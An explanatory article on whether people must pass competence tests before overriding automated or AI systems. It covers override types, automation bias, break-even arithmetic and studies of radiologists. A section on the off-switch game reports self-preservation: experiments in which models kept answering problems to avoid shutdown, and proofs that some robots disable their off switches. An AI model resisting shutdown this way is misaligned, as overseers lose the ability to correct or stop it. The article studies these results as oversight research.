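# Tiered human competence certification as a condition for overriding AI systems

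## What counts as an override, and what certification adds

Tiered human competence certification ties a person's permission to override an automated system to skill they have shown in a test or assessment. Each tier is a level of competence that unlocks a defined set of override powers. Someone on a low tier might be allowed to halt a machine but not to steer it by hand. Parts of the idea are old, since regulators license the people who run nuclear reactors and airlines regularly test their pilots. A newer question is whether the same condition should apply to people who oversee artificial intelligence, which matters in practice now that laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human overseers who can step in.

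Suppose two people at a refinery console both think the automatic controls are holding the process at the wrong pressure, but only one has qualified as the operator in charge of the unit. California law treats them differently. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the difference to a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, after which the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but to give the qualified operator the power to order one. Federal law also gives employees a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, which protects them but does not shut down the unit.

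The difference comes from the chemistry. A running unit keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that people at the console want to prevent. Shutting the unit down safely takes skill because the steps must be done in a set order. Yet people at the console can still misread it. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms, which staff attributed to a familiar problem with water in the pipework. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Under the California rule, an unqualified person at the console who is right can argue for a shutdown but cannot carry it out.

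### Automated systems, decision support and AI agents

An automated system is any machine or program that carries out a task, or part of one, without a person directing each step. Escalators and autopilots both qualify. Decision support is software that recommends and leaves the decision to a person. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself. Perez contrasts ordinary chatbots, which describe actions, with agents, which perform them through direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services.

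An overseer is the person assigned to watch an AI system and override it if needed, and how they do that depends largely on what happens when they do nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" where no output can take effect without a human contribution, and a "switch" where the process runs by default and the person can only step in to change it. A driver can be both in the same car, a gate if the car needs the driver's confirmation before each lane change and a switch if it reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. A driver who doubts a lane change only has to withhold approval, while one who doubts the route has to notice the error and act in time. The car's emergency brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it in the moment.

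Decision support ought to leave a person to approve or reject each action, but workplace rules can change that. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how, some years ago, hospital software flagged an elderly emergency patient of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The flag was a prediction, but hospital protocol required staff to act on it, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not cope and that the fluid might end up in her lungs, and he refused. A physician who overheard the dispute ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1374*, is also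 cautiously worded.

### Five kinds of override

An override is any human act that stops, rejects, replaces or bypasses what an automated system is doing or recommending. Hart and the physician overrode the same alert in different ways. Hart's refusal was a *rejection*, which declines one output or action and sends it back or leaves it undone. The physician's order was a *substitution*, which puts the person's own decision in place of the system's. Hart had to know that the fluids would do harm, while the physician had to know what would do good. A warehouse clerk can also reject an automatic reorder by cancelling it, or substitute a decision by changing the quantity.

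A *stop* halts the system in a safe state without replacing it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past. In a *takeover*, the person temporarily operates the controls directly, as when the same driver sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree and parks it by hand. A *safeguard bypass* suspends a safety limit or protection, as when a driver switches off traction control to rock a car out of deep snow.

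Herrmann describes a plant operator who ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail because she has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction holds. This is a rejection, and it affects only that warning. She might also raise the threshold at which pressure fluctuations trigger the warning. If the warning guards against an accident, raising the threshold is a safeguard bypass, because it also stops later warnings before anyone can look at them.

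AI agents often lack some of these powers, and certifying a user does not supply them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from incidents, found few controls between handing the task over and shutting the whole feature down. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface, through an administrator, a second device or, in one incident, police entering an apartment. Even a working stop control leaves design questions open. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) asks whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to roll back what it has already done.

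### Training, skill, authority and responsibility

An employer who says that a system has "a qualified human overseer" may mean that the overseer has taken a course, has passed a test of skill, has the authority to intervene, or will be held responsible if something goes wrong. Any of these can be true without the others.

Training without skill is the most common case and the easiest to miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that competence requires training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Someone who has practised only on correct outputs has attended training but hasn't shown that they can catch errors. A worker can also have the skill without the training, after learning over twenty years how a unit usually runs.

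The case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, illustrates skill without authority. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that an alert indicated one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried some risk of infection. The article does not report whether she was right about the alert, and her experience is more with patients than with software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers with the subject expertise to judge whether an output is accurate from those trained to detect AI failures. A certificate must state which of these skills it covers.

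Anyone present may press the red button on an escalator, which gives them authority without requiring training or skill. Responsibility without authority is the worst combination for the person concerned. Perez cites Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs blame without holding control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such arrangements create an illusion of human control. Responsibility can also be absent altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case from India in which a ration shop using Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, denied food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

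Certification is a formal finding, based on a test or assessment, that a person has a stated skill. It lets an employer, a regulator or a patient rely on that skill before anything goes wrong, instead of discovering its absence afterwards. It confers no authority unless a rule grants it. An intervention also requires more than certified skill and authority. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers alongside expertise and permission.

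Willingness is an important item on that list. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. All of them had the authority to press it, and doing so required no skill. According to Perez, the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but a competence test would not have improved the outcome of either.

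### Automation bias and needless distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system displayed a wrong answer. Both groups were professionals, so a qualification in the subject is evidently not enough protection against automation bias.

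*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias, or going along with the software, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors, not a count, and they may well have made fewer errors with the software than without it.

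An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and override the system even when it is right, a needless distrust that Perez calls algorithm aversion. Herrmann, drawing on Okamura and Yamada, defines over-trust as trust that exceeds the machine's actual reliability and under-trust as trust that falls short of it. Doubt is therefore not always an error. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. A nurse who gives such an alert no better than an even chance of being correct has judged it about right. The same doubt about a much more reliable system would waste effort and worsen the combined performance of nurse and software.

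A certification scheme that guards only against overseers accepting wrong outputs will tend to make them reject right ones, and vice versa. Two rates measure these faults separately. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that an overseer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer overrides. Accepting everything gives a score of zero on both. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but also overrides every right output, and would still get full marks on an examination made up entirely of machine errors.

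People who seem to show automation bias are sometimes protecting their jobs. Beebe followed the sepsis alert even though she did not believe it, because the rules made it risky to disagree. When only people who override the system have to write a justification, agreeing is easier whatever they think. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. A test of individual skill cannot correct for this pressure.

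### A power to earn or a protection to hold

On one view, override is a safety power that people should earn. Even a well-meant override can cause harm, as when someone needlessly presses an escalator's emergency stop and injures riders. Inagaki and Sheridan, two engineers who study automation, argue that the maxim "the human must have final authority over the automation" holds only in some contexts, because human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. Open access also invites abuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. People who hold this view can accept that machines make mistakes, but they think anyone who overrides one should first have shown that the result is likely to be better.

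On the other view, override is a protection that should be available to everyone the system can hurt and everyone who will have to answer for what it does. The person nearest the danger is often not the person with the credentials. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Restricting access has also led to at least one real death. Washington's transit authority kept its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. American rules for offshore oil and gas work take this second view. As printed by FindLaw, they grant all personnel the authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task when danger is imminent. A 2025 Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act*, would extend similar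 protection to health professionals who depart from an AI system's advice.

Under the offshore rules, anyone may stop the work, but the training provider OSHAcademy explains that it resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger is absent or has passed. So the two views can coexist in one workplace, as long as the rules treat stopping and restarting work as separate acts.

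On current train carriages, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes while the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Between stations, the passenger has something like the unqualified refinery worker's right to recommend, and its value depends on getting an answer. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them that the alarm had reached anyone, and the doors did not open. About thirteen passengers, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track.

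## Working out when an override does more good than harm

A passenger who pulls a train's alarm for no reason delays everyone on board, but one who pulls it because the doors have trapped somebody may save a life. Whether everyone should be allowed to pull it depends on how often each happens and how much harm each causes or prevents. The same comparison applies to any override, and it gives a first answer to when requiring skill is justified.

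Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a calculation of this kind for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It takes into account each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the probability that a failure occurs. Much the same factors can determine whether a person monitoring a system should be able to override it.

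### The break-even rule

Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong. Its overseer overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the correct ones. Overriding a wrong output prevents harm of size C_m, and overriding a correct one causes harm of size C_f.

Wrong outputs make up a share e of all cases and the overseer overrides h of them, so right overrides avert e × h × C_m per case on average. Right outputs make up the remaining 1 − e and the overseer overrides f of them, at an average cost of (1 − e) × f × C_f. Overriding helps on balance when the harm averted exceeds the cost:

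e × h × C_m > (1 − e) × f × C_f

Dividing both sides by e × f × C_m gives the break-even rule:

h/f > ((1 − e)/e) × (C_f/C_m)

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to override a wrong output than a right one. An overseer who overrides at random scores 1. The right side depends on the job. It is the number of right outputs for every wrong one, multiplied by the ratio of the harm a needless override does to the harm a justified override prevents.

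When a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, the rule requires more than half of all overrides to be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this condition "Human Correction". They prove that when the software is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows both wherever they agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if this condition holds. It failed in four of the seven clinical data sets they examined, and in all four the software was more accurate than the person.

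### Two overseers and a thousand cases

Two hypothetical overseers, Ana and Ben, each watch a system handle 1,000 cases. The system errs 5 per cent of the time, so 50 outputs are wrong and 950 are right. In this example, a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good. Ana has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent, so she rescues 30 cases and spoils 19, for a net gain of 11. Ben has a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 10 per cent, so he rescues 20 cases and spoils 95, for a net loss of 75 compared with leaving every output alone.

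Ben has some skill at the task. He is four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and he leaves nine out of ten right outputs alone. But the system produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so he still overrides far more right outputs than wrong ones.

If the system improves until it errs only 1 per cent of the time, 10 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and 990 are right. Ana then corrects 6 of the wrong outputs and spoils about 20 of the right ones, so she too does more harm than good, although her skill has not changed. If spoiling a right output does as much harm as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, Ana's overrides stop being useful once the system's error rate drops below about 3.2 per cent, and Ben's once it drops below 20 per cent.

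Costs are rarely equal, though, and changing them can reverse the verdict.

| System error rate | Harm averted by a right override, relative to the cost of a wrong one | h/f needed | Ana (h/f = 30) | Ben (h/f = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 19 | Passes | Fails |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | Fails | Fails |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | Passes | Fails |
| 1% | 200 times | About 0.5 | Passes | Passes |

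If a correct override prevents ten times as much harm as a wrong one causes, Ana's 6 rescues make up for 60 spoiled cases, and she spoils only 20. Ben's 4 rescues make up for 40, but he spoils 99, so his overrides do more harm than good. If a needless stop causes only a two-hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents, both of them do far more good than harm.

The required ratio below 1 in the last row means that someone pressing the button at random would pass, and that stopping the system every time would be better than never stopping it. If the consequences really were the same in every case, the sensible response would be to withdraw the system or make it wait for approval. More often, stops do little harm only while they are rare. Needlessly halting one warehouse robot wastes a minute, but halting robots in every aisle closes the warehouse.

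The case for a skill condition therefore depends on the kind of override. A stop that leaves things safe and is easy to undo requires little skill. In a substitution or a takeover, a bad human decision can do as much damage as a bad automated one, which brings the required ratio close to 19 or 99. A safeguard bypass can be worse still. If a wrong bypass does ten times as much harm as a right one prevents, an overseer of a system with a 5 per cent error rate needs a ratio of 190. The type of override does not determine the risk by itself, however, since an abrupt stop at a refinery can cause a release.

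The case for an override also weakens as systems improve. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, even the stop in the last row, which does little harm if mistaken, requires a ratio of about 5, which Ben does not reach. A software update can therefore make a sensible tier too lax, even if no one has lost any skill.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The rule assumes that every right override fully corrects the error. That is roughly true when a person stops the system, but a person who substitutes a decision may spot the error and replace it with a different one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found this problem with AI systems that override AI answers. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models, took the most common of 16 answers as the default, and counted how often various methods of overriding it turned wrong answers right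 or right answers wrong. When the default was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43 per cent of the time. An overseer choosing from that list could therefore recognise every error and still correct fewer than half. For substitutions, the rule should multiply the hit rate by the chance that the replacement is right.

It also gives every error the same cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In their illustrative scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert's review costs 1. If the expert is never wrong, reviewing a "safe" prediction is worth the cost if the prediction has more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. For a "warm" prediction, the chance must be more than 33 per cent.

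Their calculation includes the effort of reviewing, which the break-even rule leaves out. Ana's net gain of 11 cases at the higher error rate has to justify her attention to all 1,000. Yu and colleagues also allow for reviewer error, and show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases sent for review. In their test, that required an accuracy of about 93 per cent. General expertise in rivers would not show that a reviewer is this accurate on those cases.

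Finally, the rule treats h and f as fixed traits of a person. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. In such a task, people who demand stronger evidence before acting can lower their false override rate, but they miss more errors. Suppose Ben's employer tells him to override only when he is certain, and his h drops to 10 per cent and his f to 0.5 per cent. With a system that errs 5 per cent of the time, he now passes narrowly, rescuing 5 cases in 1,000 and spoiling nearly 5.

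Ma and Zhang found that requiring more agreement before an override can prevent only a few useful corrections or most of them. One of their methods had a model write and run eight programs for each question, and overrode the default answer if enough of them agreed on another. Raising the requirement from five programs to six cut the number of correct answers spoiled from 0.67 per 100 questions to none, while the number of wrong answers corrected fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. Another method asked a more accurate model for eight answers. Raising its requirement from five matching answers to all eight cut corrections from 9.04 to 0.52. So a test of skill has to measure both rates at the level of caution the job requires.

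Improving the system may also change the overseer's rates. If an upgrade removes the obvious errors, the remaining ones are likely to be harder for people to spot. Campagner and colleagues also warn of a "dominance trap", in which strong software leads people to stop correcting it.

### The off-switch game

So far we have assumed that an override works whenever somebody uses it. But an AI agent may be able to disable its off switch, or act before anyone can reach the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

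Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it does not know how good or bad the action it is considering would be for her. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses her. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is good for Alice and she approves it, with an average value of 30. Otherwise she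 refuses and the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average. It is worth 8 more than booking without asking because Alice prevents the bad bookings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the decision reveals which it is. A switch triggered at random would reveal nothing about the action, so the robot would have no reason to preserve it.

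The incentive weakens as the person errs more. In a second version of the hotel example, the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. Neth calculates that if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking her. In the first version, where the assistant knew much less about her wishes, asking was better unless she erred more than about 31 per cent of the time.

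These limits restate the break-even rule from the machine's side. Alice's hit rate is the share of bad bookings she refuses, and her false override rate is the share of good ones she refuses. In the second version, there are nine good bookings for every bad one, and refusing a good one loses 45 on average, while refusing a bad one avoids a loss of 5. Her hit rate must therefore be more than 9 × 9, or 81, times her false override rate. She achieves this only if she errs less than once in 82 answers, or about 1.2 per cent of the time.

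For a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting, Δ, is then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is unsure and she responds to the action's real merits, and less valuable when the robot has a strong expectation and she is likely to go against it.

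Their example of the second situation is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's ability to reason about the problem. A certification scheme that tested the wrong ability could exclude such an adult.

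Designers also cannot guarantee deference by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Later work confirmed that some uncertainty is needed, though. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty about an imperfect human's preferences will disable its switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

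Waiting for a person's decision may not be worthwhile if she lacks information, even if her judgement is perfect. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for, and neither can tell the other. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, but new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5.

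If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks her only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. She would pass a test of her judgement, but she needs a screen that shows which code is about to run.

### Obeying imperfect people

Switching a machine off is only one of the orders a person might give it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. The robot does not know at first what the person wants, and learns from the orders. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with always obeying.

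If a robot has an accurate model of a person, obeying her every order is the best policy only when she is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot can do better by working out what she wants and sometimes disobeying. The more she errs, the more it eventually gains from disobedience, although it learns more slowly because her orders are a poorer guide to her wishes. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

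This seems to support a skill condition, since the car treats two people differently according to the quality of their orders. But it depends on the machine being right about what people want and, if the machine also sorts people by competence, on it doing so accurately. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the machine is wrong about what people want. In their simulations, a person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still outperformed one that always obeyed.

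As a safeguard, they also propose that the robot obey its first ten orders, whatever they are, and use them to check its model. If the model often fails to explain the person's orders, the robot probably misunderstands her and should keep obeying. They say robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but designers should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

### When the machine's goals may be wrong

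These models assume that the machine shares the person's goals, or that its designers correctly specified its uncertainty about them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that an off switch matters most when this assumption is false. In Carey's example, a programming error has a 10 per cent chance of making the robot count a harm as a benefit. The harm is present half the time, so there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome is worth (2).

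Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because a faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. Carey then supposes that a shutdown command always takes effect, whatever the robot has concluded. The human can send the robot down a safe path worth 1 and shut it down if it leaves that path. A sound robot delivers 1 and a faulty one delivers 0, so the expected value is 0.9. Forced shutdown also fails if the robot can avoid the places where the command works.

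Carey argues that a shutdown button is for use "in the event that all other assurances failed", so it should depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, not on the accuracy of everything the machine believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that rewarding an agent with a single score cannot secure every standard requirement for accepting correction across a broad class of situations. It instead proposes ranking separate safety goals above the task, so that success at the task can never make up for resisting a shutdown.

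In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that catastrophic resistance is as likely as this literature assumes. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that gives even moderate weight to human preferences would treat it that way. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

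Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that clear requests with clear reasons often work, and points out that no model in Schlatter's experiment was doing any harm. Still, a person in a hurry may not find the right wording, and Thorstad's argument cannot cover a machine that disregards the person's preferences. Thorstad's warning about the drawbacks of proposed remedies is harder to dismiss. Some train agents to be indifferent to how long they run, which makes them give up real benefits that would take longer to achieve.

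The break-even rule uses an average error rate, which is a weakness in certification because a system's goals may go wrong. Suppose a system errs 1 per cent of the time until a faulty update corrupts its goal, after which half its outputs are wrong. If missed errors and mistaken overrides are equally harmful, the required ratio falls from 99 to 1. In the next 1,000 cases, Ben rescues 200 and spoils 50. An employer who had withdrawn his override powers because of his record under normal conditions would have lost a useful defence.

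To include such days in the average, the employer would have to guess how common they will be, since records from a period when the system was sound contain none. A thousand errors at once may also do far more than a thousand times the harm of one, especially if nobody can reverse them. Ben's own figures are uncertain too, because his hit rate on everyday mistakes may be a poor guide to how well he would notice a system competently pursuing the wrong goal.

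The value of a second check also depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. If two checkers are each right nine times out of ten, both are wrong in one case in a hundred when their errors are unrelated, but in one case in ten when they always fail together, so the second adds nothing. Campagner and colleagues report an X-ray study in which doctors were right 79 per cent of the time and software 78 per cent, but doctors using the software were right 88 per cent of the time, a gain that neither score alone would have predicted. A certification scheme could reduce this benefit by training every overseer on the same list of known failures, or by letting them check one AI system with another built from the same model.

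Independence is a good reason to let people who would fail the break-even rule on ordinary days keep a reliable stop that does little harm when used, but a much weaker reason to let them substitute their own decisions. Suppose the system ordinarily errs in 1 per cent of cases, and a wrong substitution does as much harm as a correct one prevents. Ben then does a net 95 cases' worth of damage per thousand cases in ordinary periods and prevents a net 150 per thousand in corrupted periods. The system would have to be corrupted for nearly two-fifths of its working life before his substitutions did more good than harm.

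## Checking whether skilled people override better

Ana and Ben had known hit rates and false override rates. Employers seldom have such figures for their own staff and tend to rely on job title, length of service or reputation. Studies, mostly of radiologists and bail judges, have found that these are generally poor proxies for override skill.

A certificate is worth having if its holders improve on what the system would have done alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". One of the flawed assumptions about oversight it lists is that operators are able to do the task.

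Many studies measure how much a person gains from the system's help, rather than how well that person overrides it. Suppose a diagnostic system is right 85 per cent of the time. Clara is right 90 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent with the system, while Dan is right 70 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with it. Dan gains ten points and Clara only one, so a scheme that picked overseers by how much AI helps them would certify Dan. Yet the hospital would do better to let the system decide Dan's cases without him, whereas Clara improves on the system by six points.

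### Experience among radiologists

Experience gives some protection against a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

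| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Result over 40 mammograms, compared with accepting every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 3.3 more errors |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.3 more errors |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.5 fewer errors |

The last column uses the group averages to compare rescued mammograms with spoiled ones, as for Ana and Ben. With suggestions that were wrong 30 per cent of the time, only the very experienced group rescued more than it spoiled, and by only half a mammogram in 40. If these radiologists had kept the same rates with a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, they would have rescued about 2 mammograms in 40 and spoiled about 6. The count treats every misgrading as equally harmful, which overstates the harm of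 some, since some neighbouring grades lead to the same follow-up.

The experiment used different mammograms for correct and incorrect suggestions, so some of the gap may come from differences between the images. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made participants less vigilant. Neither point explains why the very experienced group did so much better than the others on the same images.

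*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on gains from AI, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions brought no improvement on average, although they moved their answers towards those predictions.

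The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. AI predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but misled those who would otherwise have been confident, usually correctly, that the disease was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence when both came from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50 per cent chance of being present, and a shadow on the X-ray raises that to 75 per cent, or odds of three to one. The radiologist and the AI both reach this estimate from the same shadow. A radiologist who counts the two estimates as separate evidence multiplies the odds and gets nine to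 one, or 90 per cent, when the shadow supports only 75 per cent. Someone who reads X-rays very well could still make this error, because it comes from combining the opinions incorrectly.

A later analysis of the data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither a radiologist's accuracy without AI nor characteristics such as years of experience and specialist training in chest radiology predicted how much the AI would help them. But radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with the AI, so the result does not contradict the mammography experiment. Like Clara, an expert may gain little from a system and still be the best person to correct it.

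Neither experiment tested current AI. The chest X-ray model dates from 2019, and the mammography suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI. A pilot study published in July 2026 tested a commercial product. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious regions. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images.

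With the software, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy images it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent without it. The same readers became worse at noticing what the software had missed, so an examination containing only false alarms would not have detected the more dangerous change. The pilot had 60 test cases and too few readers to compare levels of experience, but it repeats the older finding of automation bias with a product that hospitals can buy.

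### Being better than the system

A person's accuracy compared with the system's is a better guide than experience to how well they will override it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that different measures, such as diagnosis scores and forecasting error rates, could be compared.

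On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did 0.46 better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust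 their own judgement. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why overseers from the same pool could improve on the AI's accuracy for birds but reduce it for hotel reviews.

A certificate would therefore have to name the task. It would also have to name the system, because the same bird-watchers would be less accurate than software that was right 95 per cent of the time. The AI in these experiments dates from mid-2023 or earlier, and better systems will have since overtaken people on many tasks where people did better, as they did with birds. The newer clinical data that Campagner and colleagues examined fit the same pattern.

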